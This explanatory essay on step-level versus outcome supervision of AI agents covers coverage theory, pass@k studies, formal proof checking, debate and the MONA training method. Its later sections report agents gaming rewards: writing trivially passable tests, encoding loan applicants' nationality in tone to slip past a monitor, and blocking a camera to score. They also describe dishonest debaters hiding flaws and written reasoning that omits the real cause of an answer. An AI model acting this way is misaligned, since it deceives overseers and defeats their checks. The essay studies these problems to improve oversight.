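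They estimate the step rewards from the totals. Suppose the final mark on a 50-step task is the number of steps the agent got right. A mark of 41 doesn't show which nine were wrong. But if attempts that take a certain step at position 7 average one mark less than otherwise similar attempts, that step is probably wrong. Least-squares regression makes this comparison for all the steps at once, and the learner can then use any method designed for step rewards.

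The coverage condition compares the data with the behaviour the learner is looking for:

C = the largest value of (how often the desired agent takes step a in state s) / (how often the data contain step a in state s)

Suppose the data come from an agent that gets 80% of steps right, and we want one that gets every step right. If the state is only the position in the task, the desired agent takes the right step at each position 100% of the time, and the data contain that step 80% of the time. C is the ratio of these frequencies, 1/0.8, or 1.25. Apart from a factor for the range of possible rewards, the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to C times the cube of the number of steps.

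For 50 steps, the cube alone is 125,000. That number comes from an upper bound, so the actual figure may be much lower, but "no harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a difference that would matter to a developer.

The proof also relies on different attempts passing through the same states. If many beginnings and many endings meet at one state, an error in the estimated reward for a beginning cannot be cancelled by the opposite error in every ending. A language model's state, however, is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that when each token is an action, their condition becomes coverage of whole attempts. In the example, C rises from 1.25 to about 70,000, which is also the average number of attempts the agent needs for one complete success. A pass/fail result has the same effect if one mistake ruins the task, because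 the state must then record whether a mistake has already happened. The theorem therefore offers little help when every attempt in a group fails.

In their model, the step rewards also always add up to the outcome. But a verifier that approves the first 40 steps of a failed attempt provides information that the outcome alone does not.

Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that learning to verify chains of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 12.8 for 50. This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because a factor of n/ln n is small enough to fit within their polynomial factors. The settings also differ, since Guo's learner judges finished chains instead of choosing steps, and sees labelled examples instead of rewards. Guo also assumes, instead of coverage, that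 two models can produce the same final answers through different intermediate steps, and the advantage of step labels disappears without that assumption.

However, the bounds in the thesis do not imply this ratio. Let T be the number of examples and d a measure of how complex the models are. Guo's upper bound on the error with step labels is d × n × ln(T/n)/T, and the lower bound on the error with outcome labels is d × n × ln(T)/T. These differ only in the logarithm. With 10,000 examples and n = 20 steps, the second is about 1.5 times the first. The thesis also extends the ratio to reinforcement learning without a proof. Guo's measurement is more useful. On MATH problems with an average of 14 steps, reaching the same verifier accuracy took 4.8 times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. This suggests that step labels have a real advantage for training verifiers, whatever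 its exact form.

### Functions that outcomes alone do not teach

A function can be hard to learn for reasons other than a shortage of examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in 2022 that supervising intermediate steps can make otherwise unlearnable functions learnable. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among 20 particular bits is odd. The learner does not know which 20 bits matter, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

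A learner that has found 19 of the 20 bits is still right only half the time, no better than guessing, because the missing bit is random and flips the answer in half of all cases. Methods that improve a model through many small adjustments, such as language model training, therefore get no signal that the model is close to the solution.

Now suppose the learner also sees the running result after each of the 20 bits. Each running result depends only on the one before it and a single new bit, so the learner can test the 100 candidates separately at each step, which takes at most 2,000 tests in total. Pass/fail verdicts on the steps would work just as well here, because if 0 is wrong, the right value must be 1.

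Parity also shows how this fits with the theorem on outcome supervision. A little over 100 examples with only the final answer are nearly always enough to identify the 20 bits by solving a system of linear equations, but gradual training cannot learn the bits from final answers alone. Jia and colleagues count the examples needed, not the computation needed to learn from them. They suggest that any advantage of process supervision seen in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms, though it is still an advantage for developers who have to use those algorithms.

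### Whether training widens coverage

In Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring test, training made a model succeed far more often but did not extend the range of problems it could solve. Researchers have debated since 2025 how general this result is, and almost all the evidence comes from training with outcome rewards. As Cai and colleagues summarise the dispute, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that such training often raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged or lower when k is large. *ProRL*, published the same year, reported that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve.

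Two other studies help explain the disagreement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The table compares models before and after training on outcome rewards. Of Cai and colleagues' five models, it includes the one whose pass@256 rose most and the one whose pass@256 fell most, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

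| Study | Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 10% → 20% | 62% → 61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20% → 28% | 68% → 67% |
| Zhou and Li | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% → 29% | 23% → 39% |
| Zhou and Li | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (from training step 25) | 12% → 43% | 75% → 62% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 7% → 20% | 42% → 57% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3% → 5% | 49% → 34% |

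Single-attempt results improved in every row, while coverage with 256 attempts rose in some and fell in others. Across all five of Cai and colleagues' models, this coverage fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, with changes ranging from −15 to +14.

Whether training extends what a model can do also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The trained version of Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the AIME problems within 64 attempts, compared with 43% for the original. At 128 attempts its lead was half as large, and at 256 it was gone.

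### Where the lost solutions go

A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, so Zhou and Li could measure what share of them a model found in 320 attempts. A puzzle can have more than one solution. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 work.

In one of their training runs, this share rose from 10% to 34% by step 50, then fell to 11% by step 275. Pass@256 rose from 23% to 60% and fell back to 39% over the same period. Fewer than 3% of the original model's answers were in a valid format, so the model was partly learning how to present an answer, and the early rise is weak evidence of new ability. The final model covers more problems than the original but far fewer than the version at step 50, so whether this run widened coverage depends on which of the two is the starting point.

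Zhou and Li then looked for the point in a solution where the variety disappeared. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and separated the chance of starting in a group from the chance of finishing correctly after that start. Training changed the probabilities of tokens before the first operation about 16 times as much as those of later tokens. The final model reached a valid solution in a given rarely chosen group 1.8% of the time, but 21% of the time when the researchers supplied the opening. With the same help, the version at step 50 succeeded 11% of the time, so the final model had become better at completing these solutions even though it had almost stopped choosing their openings.

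This is because the rewards adjust only the attempts that the agent makes, so an opening that does poorly early in training becomes rarer and has fewer chances to earn a reward. The ability can be recovered, as Zhou and Li showed by blending some of the final model's later layers with those of the version at step 50. The blended model found 37% more of the possible solutions, with no loss on single attempts. A low pass@256 after training can therefore understate what the model can do with a small hint.

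### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

If outcome training only removes bad draws, making the original model favour its own most likely solutions should give the same improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each solution with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no information from outside the model.

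On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, power sampling raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The success rate went from 10.0% to 9.6% on the 2024 problems and from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems. Always taking the most likely token did almost as well on the 2025 problems, at 13.3%. The trained model solved about 23% of the problems in each year.

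This counts against the view that training only sharpens the original model, but does not rule it out. Power sampling can only be approximated, and with the approximation, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22% on the long AIME solutions. A better sampler might improve the results within the same length limit.

In the main experiment, the original and trained models were given the same unfinished solution before each token. Where their most likely next tokens differed, the system used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the original model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. The success rate on the 120 problems was 10.0% for the original model, 18.4% for the combination, and 19.3% for the trained model alone. The trained model's tokens therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%).

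The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the original model to do the same raised its success rate to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. Later tokens borrowed from the trained model added another 5.2 percentage points. Using the original model's most likely token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from reduced randomness.

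The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers used a rule to make the original model write "Wait" where the trained model tended to, its success rate fell to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up less than 3%. The useful skill seems to be checking work or changing direction at the right moments.

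Borrowing 4% of the tokens changed the responses more than that figure suggests. The responses were about 6,200 tokens long, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed tokens. If the original model had given each of those tokens a probability of one quarter, it would have written all of them unaided about once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts. This calculation exaggerates the difference because many of the tokens were interchangeable wordings, but a small share of tokens can carry a lot of information. The borrowed tokens also changed everything that followed them, and solutions containing them were nearly twice as long as the original model's.

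With 256 attempts, the combination solved more problems than either model alone:

| System | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Original with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the original falls just short of significance. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with 72.5% for the combination, 68.3% for the original and 66.8% for the trained model. Choosing at random between the two models for each complete attempt gave only 61.5% with Qwen3-4B, so the benefit comes from combining them within a solution. The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts but not the same amount of compute, because the combination runs both models for every token.

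Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a trained model's own pass@256 can hide the value of what it learned, though they do not claim that training created solutions the original model could never write. Combining the trained and original models is close to step-level supervision in which the trained model acts as the supervisor and supplies the correct step. The combination keeps most of the trained model's accuracy and much of the original model's variety.

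### Help with tasks the agent always fails

An agent learns nothing from outcome rewards on a task where every attempt fails, so someone has to provide a first success. Cai and colleagues use a few solutions written by a teacher model. They first have the agent attempt each training problem 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems, ten the agent solved only after many attempts and ten it never solved. The agent learns to imitate these solutions, trains on outcome rewards with a suitable mix of problems, and repeats the whole cycle twice.

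Across the five models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. It differed most from ordinary outcome training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose pass@256 on MATH-500 was 74% before training, 55% after ordinary training and 88% after the curriculum. The curriculum therefore extended what these agents could do alone, as measured by success within a fixed number of complete attempts.

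The evidence has some weaknesses. Ordinary training did better than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three sets of problems. Some starting scores were oddly low. A version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had already trained to reason solved only 15% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form or length. Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum only with the original models and with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the choice of problems.

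### What step rewards have added so far

The coverage results above come from training on outcomes, in some cases with a teacher's help. The evidence on step rewards is more limited and mixed. Setlur and colleagues' result with progress rewards is still the most direct evidence that step rewards can extend what an agent can do, but Uesato and colleagues found little advantage over outcome rewards.

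Step rewards might not prevent the narrowing that Zhou and Li observed. Suppose one opening leads to a right answer 40% of the time and another 20%. A reward for progress still favours the first, and the second may still disappear. A reward for validity is the same for both openings, which should preserve more variety, but the model can also earn it by padding. One could test this by training the same model on the same problems with each kind of reward and comparing pass@k up to large values of k.

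Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recycling Failures*, write that simply adding a process reward model's scores to outcome-based training is ineffective. They use the model to find mistakes instead. When at least two attempts in a group fail, it locates the first step in each that it considers more likely wrong than right. The system picks a failed attempt that was correct for most of its length, keeps the steps before the mistake, and has a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write the rest. The agent then trains on the combined solution. (If only one attempt had failed, repairing it would make the whole group successful, and every advantage would be zero again.)

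Ren and colleagues report that their method produced higher accuracy than the other training methods they compared, and a diversity score 13.5% higher than GRPO's. The diversity score is only indirect evidence of wider coverage, because more varied attempts do not necessarily solve more problems. The verifier identifies where the agent needs help, so the agent can keep its own correct steps and learn only the part it got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 writes the corrections, and it is far more capable than the agents in the study, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A developer whose agent is already better than any available teacher would have no source for these corrections.

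## Overseeing work that the overseer could not do

DeepSeek-R1 could repair the small agents' solutions because it was much better at mathematics than they were. When the agent is more able than its overseer, the overseer can offer few corrections. The overseer may still be able to judge steps it could not have found itself, and Ought based much of its 2022 case for supervising process on this possibility.

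Ought compares trust in AI to trust in other complicated things. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had seen a very similar telescope succeed. In the forum version of its text, Ought defines process-based AI systems as ones where people can understand how the system divides up a task and directly supervise the separate steps of its reasoning. Such a system could therefore work on tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as predicting a vaccine's effects over decades. It would also have no outcome measure to game.

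The obvious worry is that developers will not want such systems. One reader of the forum version objected that they would face strong pressure to train the whole system on results, and Ought accepts that this almost always improves at least one metric. But that concerns what people will choose to build. Whether step-level supervision would work on tasks beyond the overseer's ability depends on five premises:

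1. The task divides into steps.
2. The overseer can judge each step.
3. If every step is correct, so is the whole.
4. The steps that the overseer sees are the ones that produced the result.
5. The overseer's mistakes stay rare enough over the whole length of the task.

If all five conditions hold, overseers can vouch for work far beyond their own ability. How close the conditions come to holding varies greatly with the kind of work.

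### Formal proof

Formal mathematics is the most favourable case. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof contains every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one applies a fixed rule to an axiom or an earlier result.

The kernel can certify results that it could never find because the proof supplies everything that is hard to find. For example, finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. A proof that 8,051 is not prime can state that 8,051 = 83 × 97, and the checker only has to multiply. In a longer proof, the author has to think of the right constructions and intermediate results, but the kernel receives them in the proof.

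On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that settled two well-known problems in this way. One concerns multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, and mathematicians had spent more than fifty years looking for the smallest possible exponent. By 2024 they had reached about 2.371, and many expected the answer to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper that puts the exponent at exactly 9/4. For *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the 592 modules of the Lean version and ran all 95,910 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) through two separate checking programs, which accepted them.

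The other problem concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that any two corners can be joined by a path along the edges, using no more edges than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls putting the question in 2010 to an open online collaboration of mathematicians, who tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's proof shows it is false. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports believing the result because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof.

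An expert could reasonably do this because formal proof satisfies the premises almost perfectly. The rules of logic guarantee that valid steps make a valid proof, whether or not the visible steps reflect how the model found it. The checker's error rate is also low enough for a proof of this length. If 1% of the 95,910 declarations contained a mistake and a human referee missed only one mistake in 1,000, we would still expect about one to survive. The kernel has to do far better than that, and a second, independently written kernel guards against bugs in the first.

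Certifying a finished proof in Lean lets people rely on a result they could not otherwise have trusted, but it does not make a model better at finding proofs.

### What people still have to judge

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Suppose a company asks an agent to prove that its software never lets an account balance fall below zero. If the formal version represents balances as natural numbers, for which Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, the statement is true of any software. Lean would correctly accept a proof of it even if the real software let customers overdraw their accounts.

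For the matrix result, the overseer has to read one short file instead of 592 modules. According to Maier, the file defines programs built from addition, subtraction and multiplication, counts each operation as one unit, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines the exponent from the achievable growth rates. A tool called Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in that file from Lean's three standard axioms.

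Even so, Maier found that the paper's main theorem allows programs to use division, while the formal version does not, so Lean has not certified the paper's full statement. The gap makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite number systems can do without division. Someone had to know the subject to notice the gap and see that it was minor.

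A correct theorem can also answer a different question from the one people care about. The Hirsch conjecture matters partly because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems. In its textbook form, the method moves along the edges of a polyhedron. Huiberts explains that the disproof rules out a polynomial guarantee for any version that visits only exact corners. But real software uses tricks such as slightly shifting the limits of the problem, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. Someone who knew only the certified theorem might wrongly conclude that the disproof applied to the software.

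When a result has no formal version, people have to check it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of OpenAI's October release, repeats the company's warning that some of the unformalised results could have problems. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry that month after someone found a sign error.

### Plans and research proposals

Most work has no formal statement to check against. In Ought's example, a person wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. They search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people and had no glaring flaws, discard those that fail, and combine the rest.

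An overseer can easily check whether a trial was randomised. It is harder to check whether its participants were similar enough, because somebody has to decide which similarities matter. The list of questions may itself be wrong, for example if it leaves out whether the participants were short of iron to begin with. Ought treats dividing up a task as another subtask, which an overseer could supervise like the rest. This seems to understate the difficulty, because recognising that a list of questions is incomplete takes much of the expertise needed to write a complete one.

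Yang and colleagues make a related point about training. In creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent work, several results may be good, and which is best can depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. A learned judge can score such work with few resources, but its scores are still only a proxy for what people want.

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. A model has to pick which of two proposals experts preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

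With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so the best model barely beat chance, and the score below chance may be bad luck. Still, the results don't suggest that newer models are getting better at the task. Even a person who followed their own judgement would disagree with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

Judging a proposal is a progress check, because the overseer has to predict where the work will lead. On some tasks, such as the knapsack puzzle, an overseer who could check progress perfectly would have nearly all the ability needed to do the work. Similarly, an overseer who could reliably pick the research that will succeed would already have much of what makes a good researcher.

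### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Sometimes an overseer could judge any single step, but there are too many steps to judge. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to solve this. One AI model gives an answer and splits its argument into smaller claims. A second model picks the claim it thinks is wrong, the first splits that claim further, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. If each claim splits in two, an argument with a million steps takes 20 rounds, and the person judges a single step.

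*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The debate narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to whether the library's documentation describes the version in use. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

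The method fails if the second model can detect that the argument is wrong but cannot locate the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Testing whether a number is prime shows how it arises.

By Fermat's little theorem, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. Computers can run a refined version of this test on a 600-digit number almost instantly, but if the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

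Now suppose a dishonest model claims that such a number is prime. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Its opponent has run the test, which shows that the number has a factor but not which claim is false. If the opponent guesses, it will probably attack a true claim and lose.

Each of the smallest steps, such as whether one number divides another, is trivial to check, and if all of them were correct, the conclusion would be too. But there are about 10³⁰⁰ of them. An overseer who checked a billion at random would almost certainly find nothing wrong, so the argument would look the same to them as one about a real prime.

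### A debate in which nobody has to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second model's role. The first model, the prover, still splits the argument into claims. The second, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and asserts that the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues within that claim, and a person judges the last small piece.

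In the example, the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but has no idea which. It therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and the conclusion no chance at all. For simplicity, suppose that the debate then settles the claim that the prover picks. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is:

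0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it cannot locate either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from winning without needing vastly more computation than the prover.

The protocol makes an honest prover's task harder because an estimator can defeat an argument by doubting many of its claims slightly. Suppose an argument depends on all 50 of its steps being right. An estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong, without knowing which. Each step then has a 98% chance of being right, which is hard to dispute, but the conclusion has no chance of being right.

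To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being reversed, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. For the 50-step argument, ρ is 50. Their example of a stable argument is a review in which two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

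The value of ρ has a large effect on what they can guarantee. With d levels of splitting, they show that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three levels this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but about 1 in 6 million if ρ is 50, and a training method could hardly distinguish that from noise. The estimator's work in the proof also grows about eightfold with each extra claim per level, so ten claims would multiply it by about a billion. (The 2026 revision corrects an error in the first version's main theorem, which came from the definition of stability.)

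They argue that people should be suspicious anyway of conclusions that depend delicately on many uncertain claims. This is a good rule in medicine or law, where independent pieces of evidence can support the same conclusion. It is less useful for a long calculation or a detailed plan, where one wrong step can spoil the result. The protocol rejects such an argument, even if every step is right, unless the prover can find a less fragile way to make the same case.

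### Reasoning that the overseer does not see

An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it acted needs to know whether the written steps produced the action, though how a model arrived at a proof doesn't matter. The written steps may not be what produced the result. One model wrote that there are two days in a day and still correctly counted 12 face masks, so it must have reached its answer some other way.

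Ought describes a similar problem in MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at expert level. One of its three parts seems to model how the game develops. But training adjusted all three together to win games, so that part did not have to represent the game in a way people could interpret. Training a language model on results can likewise leave its written reasoning with no clear connection to its answers.

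An overseer could ask for more detailed steps, but a model can write those after it has settled on an answer. This is fine for a proof or a computer program, since the steps have to work regardless of when the model wrote them. But a flawless list of reasons for refusing someone a loan is worth little if the real reason was something else.

### When the overseer rejects good steps

Even when the agent shows all its real steps, the overseer must make few mistakes over the whole task. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right and the overseer accepts every right one. To have a 95% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake, the agent needs an overseer that accepts no more than about 1 in 2,200 of the wrong steps. The best verifier that Pandit and colleagues tested on Olympiad-level mathematics seems to have accepted about 1 in 5 wrong steps. Extra attempts cannot make up for these errors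 because of the precision ceiling.

Wrongly rejecting steps usually costs only time, because the agent can try again. But if the overseer rejects good steps *because they cannot understand them*, supervision can make the agent worse than it was alone. Suppose that at some point in a task the agent usually uses a method the overseer doesn't know:

| What the agent writes | In 100 attempts | Overseer accepts |
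|---|---|---|
| A right step by an unfamiliar method | 70 | 0 |
| A right step by a familiar method | 5 | 5 |
| A wrong step | 25 | 5 |

Without oversight, the agent gets this step right 75% of the time. The overseer rejects every unfamiliar step and accepts one wrong step in five, so only half of the accepted steps are right. Over ten such steps, oversight lowers the chance of a correct result from 5.6% to 0.1%.

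Supervision does harm whenever the overseer accepts a smaller share of right steps than of wrong ones. Checking multiplies the odds that a step is right by τ/f, where τ is the share of right steps accepted and f is the share of wrong steps accepted. Here τ is 5/75 and f is 5/25, so the odds fall from 3 to 1 to 1 to 1. Few overseers are that bad today. But as an agent improves, more of its right steps may be unfamiliar to the overseer, and its remaining mistakes may be the most convincing ones.

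In this example, an overseer who never accepts a wrong step avoids the problem because the agent eventually writes one of the familiar right steps. But suppose only 60% of an agent's tasks can be done by familiar methods, and the other 40% need at least one unfamiliar step. Alone, the agent completes 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 66% overall. A strict overseer raises the first figure to 95% but reduces the second to zero by rejecting every unfamiliar step, so the total falls to 57%. With these success rates, strict supervision lowers the overall completion rate when more than about 29% of tasks need an unfamiliar step.

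The overseer could instead accept every step they don't understand. In the table, 80 steps would then pass, and 75 of them (94%) would be right. This works only while the agent's wrong steps look familiar. If training rewards accepted steps, the agent can learn to make its mistakes hard to understand. It is safer to have the agent break the unfamiliar step into smaller ones that the overseer can follow, but this is not always possible.

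In the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that top players at first thought was a blunder. It turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it.

### Training on approval alone

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that deliberately gives up moves like this. The method is meant to stop agents from exploiting a faulty reward through several steps that each look harmless. An overseer who doesn't recognise the strategy cannot penalise it, and ordinary training reinforces it because it earns a high reward at the end.

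In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose each step for its effect on all the rewards that follow. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, counts only the reward for the step itself plus the overseer's approval. With rᵢ as the reward for step i and aᵢ as the approval, training tries to maximise:

Ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

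The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers useful. It gains nothing from preparing a later trick the overseer doesn't know about.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Agents in both groups tried this during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

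In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The agent with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's identical finances with concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance collapsed. The agent trained with MONA scored roughly as well as is possible without knowing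 the nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

This is a clear example of visible steps that omit the real reason for a decision. It is weaker evidence that monitoring *teaches* agents to hide things, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training.

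The third experiment used a simple game in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to learn this trick. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise further ahead to perform well, but it could still do so without learning the trick if the researchers chose the right distance.

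### What approval costs

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from the rewritten application, and the researchers based approval on that decision. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality again affected the decisions.

This rules out many of the step rewards that are easiest to produce, including those that count how often a solver succeeds from a given point. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards seem to have the same problem. Padding doesn't raise their total, because they add up to the final result, but any error in measuring that result carries over to them.

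The drawback of training an agent on approval is that it won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. In Go, and in proving a theorem with a well-chosen formal statement, success is defined exactly, so there is no reason to accept this drawback. MONA makes sense where the measure of success is unreliable and the overseer cannot be sure of spotting misuse of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

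The agent is limited by the overseer's foresight, which may extend well beyond what the overseer could do alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do by taking over after each step, an agent that maximises the reward plus this approval does at least as well as the expert. The expert's own choice is always among the agent's options, so the agent departs from it only for something the expert would rate at least as highly. If approval reflected how well the best possible agent would do, MONA would produce an optimal agent.

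MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

To approve a wider range of strategies, an overseer could rely on a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring back the original problem. Traders betting on the loan agent's score might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

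### Checkers trained on easier problems

Another way to extend an overseer's judgement is to train a checker on problems that people can judge and use it on harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with the MATH competition problems, which have five levels of difficulty. They trained models to write solutions and reward models to judge them, using only levels 1 to 3, and then tested both on all five.

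The checkers helped most on the hard problems that nobody had labelled for them. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator and a checker reached 52.5% on the whole test set. Without a checker, majority voting among 256 attempts by models trained on the same levels reached at most 46.0%. Some of the gap may come from the larger number of attempts rather than from the checker.

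Sun and colleagues also used the checkers' verdicts as rewards. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained with human supervision on the easy levels only, solved 34.0% of the problems without a checker. A model of the same size that imitated solutions from all five levels solved at most 31.4%. This is direct evidence that overseers can improve an agent beyond the difficulty they can judge.

How far this extends is unclear. The hard problems were of the same kind as the easy ones, and people had already solved all of them. The models are also weak by current standards. One process reward model scored less than half as well on Pandit and colleagues' Olympiad proofs as on an older benchmark. A checker's judgement may carry over from one level of a competition to the next but still fail on a new kind of argument.

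An overseer who cannot judge hard problems also cannot tell when the checker's verdicts on them become unreliable. Formal proof partly solves this. Researchers could have a checker judge informal arguments about open conjectures, then compare its verdicts with the results once someone has proved or disproved the conjectures in Lean. For research plans, they would have to wait and see which ones worked.
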